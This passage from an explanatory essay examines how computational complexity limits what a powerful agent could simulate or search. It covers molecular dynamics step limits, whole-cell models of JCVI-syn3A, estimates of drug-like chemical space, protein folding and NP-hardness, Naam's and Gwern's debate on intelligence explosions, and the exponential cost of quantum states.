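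The serial limit also caps how much extra computing power the simulation can use. An exascale machine does the arithmetic for one step in 400 microseconds. If the messages take two microseconds per step, any computing power beyond about 200 times that machine's is wasted, because the processors spend the rest of their time waiting. The useful maximum rises to about 3,600 times with Anton 3's network, and to 400,000 times if each step takes one nanosecond to run. An agent with all of humanity's energy would finish this run no sooner than one with a millionth of it.

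| Time per step | Time to simulate 20 minutes | Largest useful advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 microseconds | 38,000 years | 200 |
| 110 nanoseconds | 2,100 years | 3,600 |
| 1 nanosecond | 19 years | 400,000 |

### Working on many moments at once

Mathematicians have found ways to divide a simulation among processors by time as well as by space. The best known is parareal. Suppose a programmer divides the simulated period into 1,000 segments. A fast but inaccurate model first runs through the whole period to guess the starting state of each segment. A thousand groups of processors then run the accurate simulation on all the segments at the same time. The end of one segment won't match the guessed start of the next, so the program uses the mismatches to correct the guesses, and the processors run the segments again.

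If P is the number of segments, K the number of rounds, and r the cost of the cheap model as a fraction of the accurate one's, the speed-up is

1 / [(K + 1)r + K/P].

With 1,000 segments, five rounds and an approximate model that takes a thousandth of the time, the program runs about 90 times faster than a plain simulation. But each round guarantees the exact result for only one more segment, so in the worst case the program needs all 1,000 rounds and takes twice as long as a plain simulation.

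Colliding molecules come close to this worst case, because a tiny error in one atom's position soon changes the paths of all the atoms around it. This may not matter to a biologist, who rarely needs each atom's exact path and would accept any typical one. But she would still need a model that used little computing power to produce realistic starting states thousands or millions of steps ahead, and such a model would answer many of her questions by itself.

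Parallel-replica dynamics avoids guessing and suits systems that stay in one state for a long time between quick changes. A protein, for example, may vibrate around one shape for a microsecond before it flips into another. If the chance of a flip in the next nanosecond doesn't depend on how long the protein has already held its shape, a thousand independent copies run in parallel should produce their first flip about a thousand times sooner than one copy would. The program then restarts every copy from the new shape.

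*Score dynamics* (2023) notes that this method relies on transition state theory, the standard account of such rare jumps. That assumption is reasonable for one protein, but in a whole cell reactions happen somewhere at almost every moment, so there is no long wait to split among the copies.

The other way to reduce the number of steps is to make each one longer. *Score dynamics* presents a trained model that moves a molecule forward by picoseconds at a time. A one-picosecond step would replace 500 ordinary ones, which would cut the 38,000 years to 76 if each step took no longer to compute. Grouping atoms into larger particles also allows longer steps, because heavier particles vibrate more slowly. Both methods approximate the full calculation, so they help the agent only if the approximation is good enough.

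### Does every system have a shortcut?

Some systems can be predicted without simulating every step. For a single planet around a star, Isaac Newton's laws lead to a formula for the planet's position, and calculating that position a million years ahead takes about as much work as calculating it for tomorrow. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has long argued that many natural systems allow no such shortcut, and he calls them computationally irreducible. *The Slowdown Theorem* (Gorard, 2018) defines an irreducible system as one that nobody can predict in fewer computational steps than the system itself takes.

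Wolfram drew the idea from cellular automata, in which a fixed rule determines each row of black and white squares from the row above. Under rule 30, the color of a square depends on the square directly above it and that square's two neighbors. The new square is black if only the left one of these three is black, or if the left one is white and at least one of the other two is black. Starting from a single black square, this rule produces an irregular pattern that looks partly random. Wolfram conjectured that the only general way to find a distant row is to work out the rows before it, and that much of nature behaves in the same way.

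Gorard calls this a conjecture and proves a narrower result. Suppose a physical system contains a computer, and some method could always predict the system's final state in fewer steps than the system takes to reach it. An engineer could program the computer to run that method on the system and then do something other than what it predicts. The prediction would be wrong, so no such method can work for this system. Alan Turing used the same kind of argument in 1936 to prove that no program can determine in every case whether another program will ever stop.

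The theorem proves that at least one irreducible system exists, and the example in the proof is a machine built to make its own forecast wrong. A bacterium contains no such machine, and nobody has shown that a bacterium is irreducible. The proof also assumes a closed, deterministic system with separate, countable states, and Gorard notes that it doesn't apply where quantum measurements give random results.

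Even if a system is irreducible, a simulation of it can run faster than the system itself, because irreducibility concerns the number of steps, not the time each one takes. Astronomers can simulate billions of years of planetary motion in weeks, since a computer needs only microseconds to calculate a step that covers several days. Simulations of atoms run far slower than real time, because each step can cover only a femtosecond or two and no computer can calculate a step nearly that fast.

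A system's coarse features may also be easy to predict when its details are not. Nobody can follow the 10²² or so molecules in a litre of air, but their pressure depends only on their number, the volume and the temperature. Collisions make individual paths unpredictable, but they also quickly erase most traces of how the molecules started out, which makes their average behaviour reliable.

How fast a bacterium divides is also a coarse feature. A biologist can compute it without simulating the bacterium's atoms if some smaller set of quantities, such as the numbers and positions of its proteins, determines the answer. No theorem establishes whether such a set exists for a living cell, so biologists have to build the simpler model and compare it with a real cell.

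### The smallest living cell

The cell best understood for simulation is JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California stripped down to 493 genes. It is about 400 nanometres across and divides roughly every 105 minutes.

Stevens and colleagues built the model closest to the atomic level. They merged each group of about four heavy atoms, with their hydrogens, into a single bead, which makes a simulation roughly a thousand times faster. They then placed about 60,000 soluble proteins, 503 ribosomes (the machines that make proteins), 1.3 million lipids and the chromosome in water. The model had 561 million beads, and the standard software couldn't run it. They expected to simulate 10 to 100 microseconds in the foreseeable future, but even 100 microseconds is less than a sixty-millionth of the cell's life.

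Their method also leaves out chemical reactions, so the simulated cell can't feed or grow. Its molecules would have too little time to mix, so the results would depend on the starting arrangement the researchers chose.

Software caused part of the difficulty. The program GROMACS could number at most about 179 million particles, according to BioExcel, a European centre that helps develop it. BioExcel's team has since raised that limit and simulated a scaled-down version of the cell for 100 nanoseconds, but still has trouble keeping longer runs stable. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) presents a version with half the real diameter, and so an eighth of the volume, chosen to make the computation more manageable.

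A much coarser model, which does not represent individual atoms, has simulated a cell's whole life cycle. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, March 2026) reports simulations in which the cell copies its DNA, makes proteins, grows and divides. The model represents the chromosome as a chain of beads that move randomly, each standing for ten letters of DNA. Proteins and RNA molecules move through a grid of cubes and react by chance when they meet, so each simulated cell has a slightly different history. The model uses ordinary differential equations to track the small molecules of metabolism.

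These calculations run side by side and exchange results, so a shortage of DNA's building blocks, for example, slows chromosome copying. New lipids and proteins enlarge the membrane until the cell divides.

Each run took four to six days on two graphics processors, and the 50 runs together used 15,000 processor-hours, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). Each run was about 55 to 80 times slower than the living cell. Simulating chromosome copying had nearly doubled the running time until the team gave that task its own processor, according to Yates's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026).

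An earlier whole-cell model was faster but left out more. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* describes a simulation of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a natural bacterium with 525 genes, that advanced in one-second steps and took about as long as the real cell. It assumed the cell's chemistry was well mixed, so it didn't have to compute where each molecule was.

By the same arithmetic as for *E. coli*, an atomic simulation of JCVI-syn3A's full cycle would take nearly 10³² FLOP. Two graphics processors of the type the team used can perform about 10¹⁹ FLOP in five days, so the coarse model, which doesn't track every atom, needs roughly ten trillion times less computation. That factor is larger than the gain from computing with all of humanity's energy at Landauer's limit. The coarse model also avoids the serial limit, because its time steps are far longer than a femtosecond.

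The researchers needed measurements to make this saving. An atomic simulation could, in principle, calculate how fast two proteins react from the forces between their atoms, whereas a coarse model needs the reaction rate as an input. According to *Virtual cells*, a 2026 review, researchers must estimate a great many such values to model large networks of genes and proteins. Thornburg and colleagues used fluorescence images of real cells to constrain how the simulated cell grows. They based the speed of DNA copying, 100 letters a second, on measurements of related bacteria. Their collaborators also showed by experiment that the cell divides symmetrically.

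The results agree well with the living cell. Yates reports that the simulated cycle came within two minutes of the real one on average. While a cell is copying its DNA, it has more copies of the region where copying starts than of the region where it ends. The simulated ratio was 1.28, compared with about 1.2 from DNA sequencing. The model also matched measured ribosome counts and RNA lifetimes. But this agreement only partly validates the model, because the researchers repeatedly refined it with experiments on the same organism. A stricter test would be to predict the effect of removing a gene or changing the nutrients before anyone measured it.

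The model also has known gaps. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* reports that it leaves out polysomes, groups of ribosomes that read the same RNA molecule, and so makes slightly too little of some large proteins. More seriously, the two copies of the chromosome did not move apart by themselves, so the researchers had to add an invented force of about 12 piconewtons to separate them.

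Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026), in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, simulated chromosome separation without that force. SMC complexes are protein machines that pull DNA into loops. They tested 27 combinations of the number of complexes on the chromosome, their speed and how long they stay attached. Multiplying these three values and dividing by the length of the chromosome gives a rough measure of how much of the DNA is in loops. When this measure exceeded one, the copies nearly always separated. The simulations suggest that the loops could be enough to separate the copies, but the real values in JCVI-syn3A have to come from experiments.

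Earlier, in the whole-cell model, the simulated chromosome had shrunk into a clump as the loops formed, while electron microscope images of real cells show it spread through the whole interior. Maytin and colleagues corrected this by temporarily tripling the width of the beads so that they pushed one another apart.

They offer two explanations for the clumping. For every two seconds of the cell's life, the computer had time to simulate only microseconds of the chromosome's random motion, which may have been too little for the chromosome to spread out again. Or the model may lack a real force, perhaps the electrical repulsion between strands of DNA. More computing power could help tell these apart, because if the chromosome still clumped after the full two seconds of motion, the fault would lie in the model.

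## Searching spaces too large to list

Designing a protein, unlike simulating a known one, requires searching among candidates whose number grows exponentially with the protein's length.

### What a full list would cost

Cells build proteins as chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20ᴺ possible proteins of length N. A mid-sized protein has about 300 amino acids, according to *How Many (Smallish) Organic Compounds Are There?*, and there are about 10³⁹⁰ chains of that length. Lloyd's estimate for the observable universe is roughly 10¹²⁰ operations, which at one protein per operation would be enough to test every protein up to 92 amino acids long. A computer running on the Sun's whole output, at 10⁴³ FLOP/s and one FLOP per protein, would reach length 45 in a billion years.

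Testing a candidate takes far more than one FLOP. Simulating 50,000 atoms, enough for a small protein in water, for one microsecond takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP at the rate estimated above for the bacterium. If every candidate needed a test of that size, the solar computer could exhaustively search sequences of only up to 32 amino acids. That is just 13 fewer than at one FLOP per candidate, because each extra amino acid multiplies the number of candidates by 20. For the same reason, 10¹² times as much computing power lets an agent exhaustively search sequences only nine amino acids longer.

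### How many drug-like molecules are there?

Most drugs are much smaller than proteins, and writers on drug discovery often state that 10⁶⁰ of them are possible. The figure goes back to a footnote by the chemists Bohacek, McMartin and Guida, which *How Many (Smallish) Organic Compounds Are There?* reproduces. They imagined a chain of 30 atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or sulphur, with about six choices at each position. That gives 6³⁰, or 2 × 10²³, different chains. A chemist could close a ring in such a chain in about 30 × 28 / 2 = 420 ways, and could cut off a piece and reattach it as a branch in about 30² = 900 ways. Four rings and ten branches multiply the number of chains by

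420⁴ × 900¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁰,

which makes about 10⁶³ molecules in all.

Bohacek and colleagues presented this as a very rough estimate. It counts some molecules more than once, because closing the same rings in a different order gives the same molecule. The University of Jena's *How many small molecules could be out there?* criticizes readers for taking the number out of context and notes that Google's Gemini now returns it as the correct answer.

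Other methods give very different numbers. Polishchuk, Madzhidov and Varnek (2013), in *Estimation of the size of drug-like chemical space based on GDB-17 data*, started from a database of small molecules that a program had generated systematically, and fitted the formula

log₁₀ M = 0.584 × N × log₁₀ N + 0.356,

where M is the number of molecules and N the number of atoms other than hydrogen. Drugs that people take by mouth mostly weigh less than 500 daltons (a hydrogen atom weighs about one), which corresponds to an N of about 36 and an M of about 10³³. The University of Jena page uses lists with fewer exclusions. In these the number of molecules grew by about 21 percent per dalton, and continuing that growth gives about 10⁴⁰ molecules up to 500 daltons.

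At the low end, *Molpher* cites an estimate of 10²³ molecules, based on the chemical groups found in known compounds. At the high end, *Elucidating the Size of Chemical Space with Assembly Theory* (Morales Parra, Patarroyo and colleagues, 2026) estimates 10¹¹⁷ molecules below 500 daltons. It sorts molecules by the fewest joining steps needed to build them, and the estimate covers those that need up to 25. But the data are complete only up to four steps, so the estimate depends on a very long extrapolation.

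Whether brute force could ever work depends on which of these numbers is right. The table shows how long an agent would need to test every molecule, using 10¹⁷ FLOP per molecule.

| Estimate | Source | Time with A = 10¹² | Time with A = 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Cited in *Molpher* | 300 years | 1 millisecond |
| 10³³ | Polishchuk and colleagues | 3 trillion years | 4 months |
| 10⁴⁰ | University of Jena | 3 × 10¹⁹ years | 3 million years |
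| 10⁶⁰ | Bohacek and colleagues | 3 × 10³⁹ years | 3 × 10²⁶ years |
| 10¹¹⁷ | Morales Parra and colleagues | 3 × 10⁹⁶ years | 3 × 10⁸³ years |

Chemists today work at the bottom of this range. *Sampling a trillion-sized GDB-20 database of drug-like molecules by generative artificial intelligence* describes GDB-17, an earlier list of 166 billion molecules with up to 17 atoms besides hydrogen. *Virtual fragment screening for DNA repair inhibitors in vast chemical space* reports that chemists can now dock several billion compounds, meaning they can estimate by computer how well each one fits into a protein.

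### Why size alone is not difficulty

A deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, more than the usual estimate of the number of drug-like molecules. A child can sort the deck in a few minutes without going through those orders, because each card has a correct place that doesn't depend on where the others are.

The University of Jena page gives an example from biology. To compare two genes, biologists line up their letters and leave gaps where one gene has letters the other lacks. Two sequences of 1,000 letters can line up in about 2 × 10⁶⁰⁰ ways, yet first-year students learn to find the best alignment. Their program starts with the shortest opening stretches of the two sequences and works up to the full length. It computes the best alignment for each pair of stretches from three it has already found, so the task takes about a million steps.

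Drug design can also be easy or hard, depending on how the parts of a molecule interact. A molecule with twenty sites and twenty possible groups at each has about 10²⁶ forms. If each group adds a fixed amount to the binding strength regardless of the other groups, a chemist can find the best form with 20 × 20 = 400 tests. If each group also affects its neighbours along a chain, 19 × 400 = 7,600 measurements of neighbouring pairs are enough, and the chemist can find the best form from them with the method used to align genes. If every group can affect every other, nobody knows a general shortcut.

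If a fraction f of the candidates is good enough, testing at random finds one after about 1/f attempts on average, however large the space. If one in a billion drug-like molecules would work, for example, finding one would take about a billion tests, even if another 10⁵¹ good molecules remained undiscovered. Random testing doesn't require a full list of candidates either. *Representative Random Sampling of Chemical Space* (Monterrubio-Chanca and von Rudorff, 2025) presents a way to draw unbiased samples of molecules with up to 30 atoms without listing them.

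Chemists can also build up a good molecule in stages. In the fragment screening study, researchers looked for molecules that block OGG1, a DNA-repair enzyme, by starting with small fragments and enlarging the promising ones. The core of one inhibitor had 13 atoms besides hydrogen, and the finished molecule had 26. Polishchuk and colleagues' formula gives about 650 million possible molecules of the smaller size and 7 × 10²¹ of the larger. A screen of several billion compounds could therefore cover every possible core but only about a trillionth of the finished molecules. The method works when a weakly binding fragment keeps its position as the molecule grows, and a chemist has to check that it does.

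### Levinthal's paradox

A new protein is a loose chain that folds into a particular shape, which determines what the protein does. The chain has far more possible shapes than it could try one by one. Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, considered a chain of 150 amino acids with 300 rotating bonds. With about ten distinguishable angles per bond, it has about 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations. Real proteins fold within seconds, and Levinthal estimated that a chain could try at most about 10⁸ configurations in that time.

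The puzzle remains even with far fewer conformations. Encyclopedia.pub suggests three per amino acid, which gives 3¹⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁴⁷, for a chain of 100. Trying them all at 10¹³ a second would take 1.6 × 10²⁷ years, but proteins generally fold in milliseconds to seconds (Karplus, 1997).

A random search is like a ball rolling over a flat golf course with a single hole. If the ground slopes towards the hole, the ball finds it much sooner. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) used a simple model to show that a slight slope is enough. The model assumed that a wrong local shape has a few kT more energy than the right one, where kT is roughly the energy of random thermal motion.

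A short calculation shows why this helps so much. Suppose each amino acid has one right shape and two wrong ones, and each wrong shape has extra energy U. Wrong shapes are then less common by a factor of e^(−U/kT), and the chance that all 100 amino acids are right at the same moment is

1 / (1 + 2e^(−U/kT))¹⁰⁰.

With no extra energy, the chance is one in 5 × 10⁴⁷. With an extra energy of 2kT, it is about one in 2.5 × 10¹⁰, so a chain that tried 10¹³ arrangements a second would need about 2.5 milliseconds.

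This calculation treats each amino acid as independent, like the cards in the deck, but real amino acids interact. *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* (Ivankov and Finkelstein, 2020) argues that a slope alone can't explain folding, because proteins also fold when the folded and unfolded states are equally stable and there is no overall slope. A folding chain loses freedom of movement and gains stabilising contacts. On the flat golf course, it would lose all its freedom before it gained any contacts, so it would face an energy barrier that grows in proportion to its length L.

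Ivankov and Finkelstein's answer is that a small folded region forms and then spreads. Amino acids inside this region already have their contacts, and only those at its surface lack some. The barrier therefore grows like the surface of a ball, as L^(2/3). *Life in Phases* gives the resulting folding time as between

10 ns × exp(0.5 × L^(2/3)) and 10 ns × exp(1.5 × L^(2/3)),

depending on how complicated the fold is. For 100 amino acids, the range runs from half a millisecond to about 12 days. This still grows faster than any polynomial, but far more slowly than 3ᴸ.

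Levinthal himself concluded instead that a protein follows a fast path to a stable shape, which need not be the one with the lowest energy. His evidence included an enzyme that refolded fastest at 37°C and much more slowly at higher temperatures, although once folded it stayed intact up to 90°C. Ivankov and Finkelstein think that most small proteins do reach the lowest energy, because they arrive at the same shape by many routes. In computer experiments in 1994, model chains also folded quickly to their lowest-energy shape if it was clearly more stable than the alternatives.

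### What the hardness proofs cover

Mathematicians have proved that finding the lowest-energy shape of a protein is NP-hard, but only for simplified models. In one of these, the HP model, each amino acid is either hydrophobic (H), meaning it avoids water, or polar (P). The chain lies on a grid with each amino acid at its own point, and the energy falls by one unit for each pair of H's that sit side by side on the grid but are not neighbours in the chain. Bahi, Bienia and colleagues (2013) note in *Is protein folding problem really a NP-complete one?* that finding the lowest-energy arrangement for any given sequence is NP-hard on both square and cubic grids. They also found that the proof allows shapes that no real protein could take.

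In a proof of this kind, a mathematician translates any instance of a problem already known to be NP-hard into a sequence of H's and P's whose best fold would reveal the answer. Like other worst-case results, such a proof doesn't show that the sequences in living cells are hard, or that an approximate answer is hard to find. Sargsyan and Hsu (2026), in *Position*, point out that the AI system AlphaFold predicts protein structures with accuracy comparable to experiments, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

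Physicists have similar results for spin glasses, magnetic materials in which neighbouring atoms pull each other in conflicting directions. In the standard model, each atom has a spin sᵢ of +1 or −1, and the energy is

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where the sum runs over pairs of interacting atoms. Jᵢⱼ is positive if a pair prefers to point the same way and negative if it prefers to point in opposite ways. Three atoms that all prefer to oppose one another can't all succeed, a conflict that physicists call frustration. Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that finding the lowest energy is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, and also on a flat grid in a magnetic field. Without the field, a flat grid takes only polynomial time.

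Hardness results also cover practical methods in chemistry, such as Hartree–Fock, which treats each electron as if it moved in the average field of the others. Sargsyan and Hsu translate the spin problem into Hartree–Fock and report that finding the best possible solution is NP-hard. Chemists still use the method routinely because ordinary molecules seldom resemble the instances in the proof and a good local solution is often enough.

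For many NP-complete problems, the hard instances are also rare. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) describes work from 1991 in which the hard instances clustered around a critical value of a measurable property, such as how tightly a puzzle constrains its answer. If there are few constraints, almost any guess can lead to a solution, and if there are many, a program soon finds a contradiction and can stop. The program has to explore a large part of the space only when the constraints are between these extremes.

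### Nature gets stuck too

If physical systems always found their lowest-energy state quickly, an experiment could solve problems that no efficient program can. Bringsjord and Taylor, in *P=NP*, argued that soap films do this. When two parallel glass plates joined by pegs are dipped in soapy water and pulled out, a film forms between the pegs, and its edges trace lines that connect them. The shortest such network is called a Steiner tree, and finding it is NP-hard. Since a computer can simulate a soap film efficiently, Bringsjord and Taylor concluded that P equals NP.

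In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson tested the claim that soap film finds the shortest network connecting a set of pegs, using two glass plates, copper rods for pegs and a tub of soapy water. The film usually found the shortest network with three or four pegs, but it failed more often as he added pegs. The same pegs could give different networks on different dips, and some networks left a peg out. The film sometimes took about ten seconds to settle, even with four or five pegs. Aaronson compares a film stuck in a longer network to a rock in a mountain crevice, which would have to roll uphill before it could reach a lower valley.

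Glass is a more familiar example, because atoms in a quickly cooled liquid can become trapped in a disordered arrangement even though a crystal would have less energy. Proteins can also misfold, as prions do. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* reports that only a small fraction of amino acid sequences fold reliably, and *Computational complexity of the landscape I* explains that evolution has selected the sequences that do. Aaronson adds that there is no particular reason to expect an artificial protein designed to encode a hard logic puzzle to fold as quickly as a natural one.

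To predict a soap film or a cooling liquid, a simulator therefore only has to find where the system gets stuck, which it can do by following the same steps as the system. This doesn't require solving an NP-hard problem. The hardness proofs apply to finding the best possible arrangement, which a laboratory experiment can't guarantee either, so they are no reason to think that experiments can find designs that simulation can't. The laboratory's advantage is that a physical test often runs far faster than a computer can simulate it.

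### Naam's argument and Gwern's replies

Naam based his doubts about a sudden leap in AI on the history of computational chemistry. Since the field began in the 1950s, the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of trillions, but the calculations are still hard. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the work grows as the square of the problem's size. Naam applied the same growth to the design of minds. An AI system twice as intelligent as its makers could then design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as those makers, which is 70 percent as intelligent as the system itself. Gwern objects that the system could copy itself, which would produce an equally intelligent successor with little effort.

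Gwern reconstructs the wider argument as a chain of premises, starting with the claim that most tasks an intelligent agent must solve are in NP or harder classes. The reply is again that these classes describe worst cases and exact answers. An agent can use a method that is fast on typical cases or exploits the structure of its particular problem. It can also accept a small chance of error, or change the task. For example, warehouse owners put lines or barcodes on the floor so that robots can locate themselves without solving a hard vision problem. Similarly, a drug company that can't find a molecule to block one protein can target another protein involved in the same disease.

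Planning software is a counterexample to the argument's next assumption, that agents can solve hard problems only when they are small. Many planning tasks translate into satisfiability problems, in which a program looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. In 2012 results that Gwern quotes, a planner solved one with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds. The number of possible combinations of values for that many variables has about six million digits.

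The travelling salesman problem shows how much an agent gains by accepting an approximate answer. The exact solutions mentioned earlier stop at 85,900 cities, but Gwern reports that by 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the best possible one, or less than 500 metres extra on a trip of 1,000 kilometres. They could be sure of this without knowing the best route, because a program that relaxes some of the rules, for example by letting the salesman travel half of one road and half of another, can compute a length that no real route can beat. The best route found so far can be shortened by at most the difference between its length and this minimum.

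Naam argues that because only small problems can be solved, the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Gwern replies that Naam wrongly holds resources fixed, and that specialised chips and careful programming can give gains of several orders of magnitude. But extra computing power increases the size of solvable problems far more when the computation needed grows polynomially with problem size than when it grows exponentially. Naam is therefore right about exact quantum chemistry and exhaustive search, but wrong about many of the approximate methods that chemists use.

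The remaining premises of Naam's argument are that an agent gains little from being slightly better, both immediately and in the long run. Gwern answers that a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and that a shipping company with a profit margin of only a few percent gains a lot by cutting costs by one or two percent. Small leads also add up. In 2016 the best chess program's rating implied an expected score of 94 percent per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which would have given it about a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match.

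The last step of the argument is that individual AI systems have small effects, so their total effect must be small. Gwern replies that software is easy to copy, so many systems could work at once even if none could solve larger problems than a person can. But running a million copies of a program that tests molecules takes a million times the hardware, and tests only 10⁶ times as many molecules.

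Gwern's replies refute the general argument, because complexity theory alone can't show that an AI system would have little effect. But they don't show that any particular search is easy. Gwern acknowledges this and asks for a detailed analysis of the task and resources before anyone claims a limit.

### Where a near-best answer is useless

A salesman can accept a route that is 0.05 percent too long, even if it visits the cities in a completely different order from the best one, because he only cares about its length. But a biochemist who wants to know a protein's shape needs the right arrangement, and a shape with nearly the lowest energy can be entirely wrong.

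Ivankov and Finkelstein report that a protein's folded state is only a few kilocalories per mole more stable than its unfolded one. At room temperature, an energy difference of 1.4 kilocalories per mole changes the strength of binding by a factor of ten. Moving part of an amino acid by an ångström, roughly the width of an atom, can make a tightly packed shape much less stable. A search that stopped a few kilocalories per mole above the minimum energy could therefore return the wrong fold or an unfolded chain.

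Codes are an even clearer case, because a key with one wrong digit won't decrypt the message. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. At one operation per key, the solar computer could try about 3 × 10⁵⁹ of them in a billion years, which is fewer than one in 10¹⁷. Code designers also choose problems that are hard in typical cases, so the replies about average cases and special structure don't help.

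A problem that is too large to solve by brute force can often be changed into an easier one. Gwern points out that intelligence agencies get around encryption by stealing keys, intercepting computers in the post and exploiting faulty software, so the difficulty of the mathematics is often among the least important obstacles. *10 quick takes about AGI* likewise predicts that some codes would withstand a superintelligence, but that this probably wouldn't limit it much in practice. It also notes that engineers design computer chips, which might seem hopeless to someone who thought they had to try designs at random.

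Most drugs only need to bind well enough, reach the right tissue and do no serious harm, so the search doesn't have to find the tightest-binding molecule out of 10⁶⁰. But a molecule is harder to check than a route, and chemists have no computed limit to show how close it is to the best possible.

### What exponential effort buys

Even when a search keeps finding better answers, the improvements may come slowly. The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to make this point in a blog post for CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. Over more than 30 years, the computing power available to chess programs grew exponentially and their algorithms improved at a similar pace, but their Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill, rose in a nearly straight line.

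Felten suggested that designing better machines might work the same way. If a machine's intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to log I, then its intelligence at time T is roughly proportional to T log T, which grows only slightly faster than a straight line. He argued that people who predict an intelligence explosion need to explain why machine design doesn't resemble chess, though he did not claim to know that it does.

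How slow this progress looks depends on the scale. An Elo lead of 100 points gives a player an expected score of 64 percent, and every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. If a player's rating rises in a straight line, the player's odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Felten's graph shows diminishing returns in rating points, but a player who cares only about winning may see no slowdown until a win is nearly certain.

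Drug searches can behave in a similar way. Suppose the binding energies of candidate molecules follow a bell curve, and one standard deviation corresponds to a tenfold difference in binding strength. The best of a billion random molecules would be about 6 standard deviations above the average. With a trillion times more computing power, a chemist could test 10²¹ molecules, and the best would be about 9.5 standard deviations above the average. That molecule would be only 58 percent further from the average, but it would bind about 3,000 times more strongly than the best of the billion.

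This assumes the simulation ranks the molecules correctly. If its errors vary as widely as the true binding energies, on average half of the top-ranked molecule's apparent lead over a typical molecule is error. Simulating more molecules doesn't reduce that share, because a longer search also finds molecules with larger errors in their favour. The chemist needs a more accurate simulation, or has to make and measure the leading candidates.

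## Quantum matter and quantum computers

An accurate simulation of a molecule has to describe its electrons with quantum mechanics, and the size of the full description grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

### The exponential wall

An electron has a property called spin, which can be up or down. Quantum mechanics describes one spin with two numbers, called amplitudes, whose squared sizes give the probabilities of finding it up or down. Two spins have four possible arrangements, each with its own amplitude. Each additional spin doubles the number of amplitudes, so N spins need 2ᴺ.

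If the spins were independent, 2N numbers would be enough. If the first spin had amplitudes a and b and the second had c and d, the four arrangements would have amplitudes ac, ad, bc and bd. But two spins can be in a state where they are either both up or both down, with equal probability. Then ad and bc would have to be zero while ac and bd are not, which is impossible. Physicists call such spins entangled, meaning that separate descriptions of each spin can't give their joint state.

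The physicist Walter Kohn (1999), in his *Nobel Lecture*, called this growth an "exponential wall". He assumed that an accurate wave function needs between three and ten parameters for each variable. N electrons have 3N position variables, so the number of parameters is

M = p³ᴺ, with p between 3 and 10.

With three parameters per electron coordinate, the lowest value of p, a computer that can handle 10⁹ parameters can treat at most six electrons. Kohn thought that clever methods might raise the limit to about 20. A hundred electrons would take 3³⁰⁰ parameters, or about 10¹⁴³, which Kohn rounded up to 10¹⁵⁰. If the work grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a computer 10²⁵ times more powerful could handle only 17 more electrons.

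titotal illustrates the problem with salt, whose basic unit of one sodium and one chlorine atom has 28 electrons. On a grid with ten points in each direction, the wave function has 1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The arithmetic is right, but it overstates the difficulty. Electrons with the same spin are interchangeable, and swapping two of them only changes the sign of the wave function. So with 14 electrons of each spin, about 10⁶² values are independent. Twenty of the 28 electrons sit in inner shells that hardly change when atoms bond. If a chemist treats those as fixed, describing the other eight takes about 2 × 10²¹ values on the same grid.

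Kohn pointed out that the quantities chemists want, such as the energy, depend on only a few variables. Some wave functions that are very inaccurate as a whole still give these quantities accurately.

### Compressing a quantum state

In many molecules and materials, most of the entanglement is between particles that are close together. A tensor network uses this pattern to store a state without listing all its amplitudes. The simplest kind, a matrix product state, suits particles in a row. Each particle has two D × D matrices, or tables of numbers, one for up and one for down. To find the amplitude of an arrangement such as up-down-up, a program multiplies the matching matrices in order and reduces the product to a single number. N particles then take 2ND² numbers. For 100 particles and a D of 100, that is two million numbers, compared with 1.3 × 10³⁰ amplitudes in the full list.

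D, called the bond dimension, limits the entanglement between the two sides of any cut through the row. If D is one, the particles are independent. The most entangled states of N spins need a D of about 2^(N/2), so the computing resources needed again grow exponentially with N. Physicists have proved that entanglement stays limited in the lowest-energy state of a chain with short-range forces if exciting the chain takes some minimum energy. No general proof covers three-dimensional materials.

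Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, tested a three-dimensional tensor network on a standard model of a magnet, in cubes of 27 to 1,000 sites. The computation per site hardly grew with the size of the cube, and the relative error stayed nearly constant, even though a full description of the largest cube would need about 10³⁰¹ amplitudes. But they had enough computing power only for small values of the bond dimension D, too small to show how quickly the error falls as D rises. Real materials also have more complicated interactions than this model.

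Compression works less well for a system that is changing. After a sudden disturbance, such as a pulse of light, entanglement typically spreads at a steady rate. The D needed then grows exponentially with the simulated time, even if the state starts out simple.

### Ground states in the worst case

A molecule's ground state is its state of lowest energy. Chemists compare ground-state energies to work out which structures are stable and which reactions can happen. Finding these energies is QMA-complete in general, meaning that the problem belongs to the class QMA and a fast method for it would give fast methods for every other problem in the class. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP. It contains the yes-or-no problems for which a quantum computer can check a proposed proof, given as a quantum state, in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

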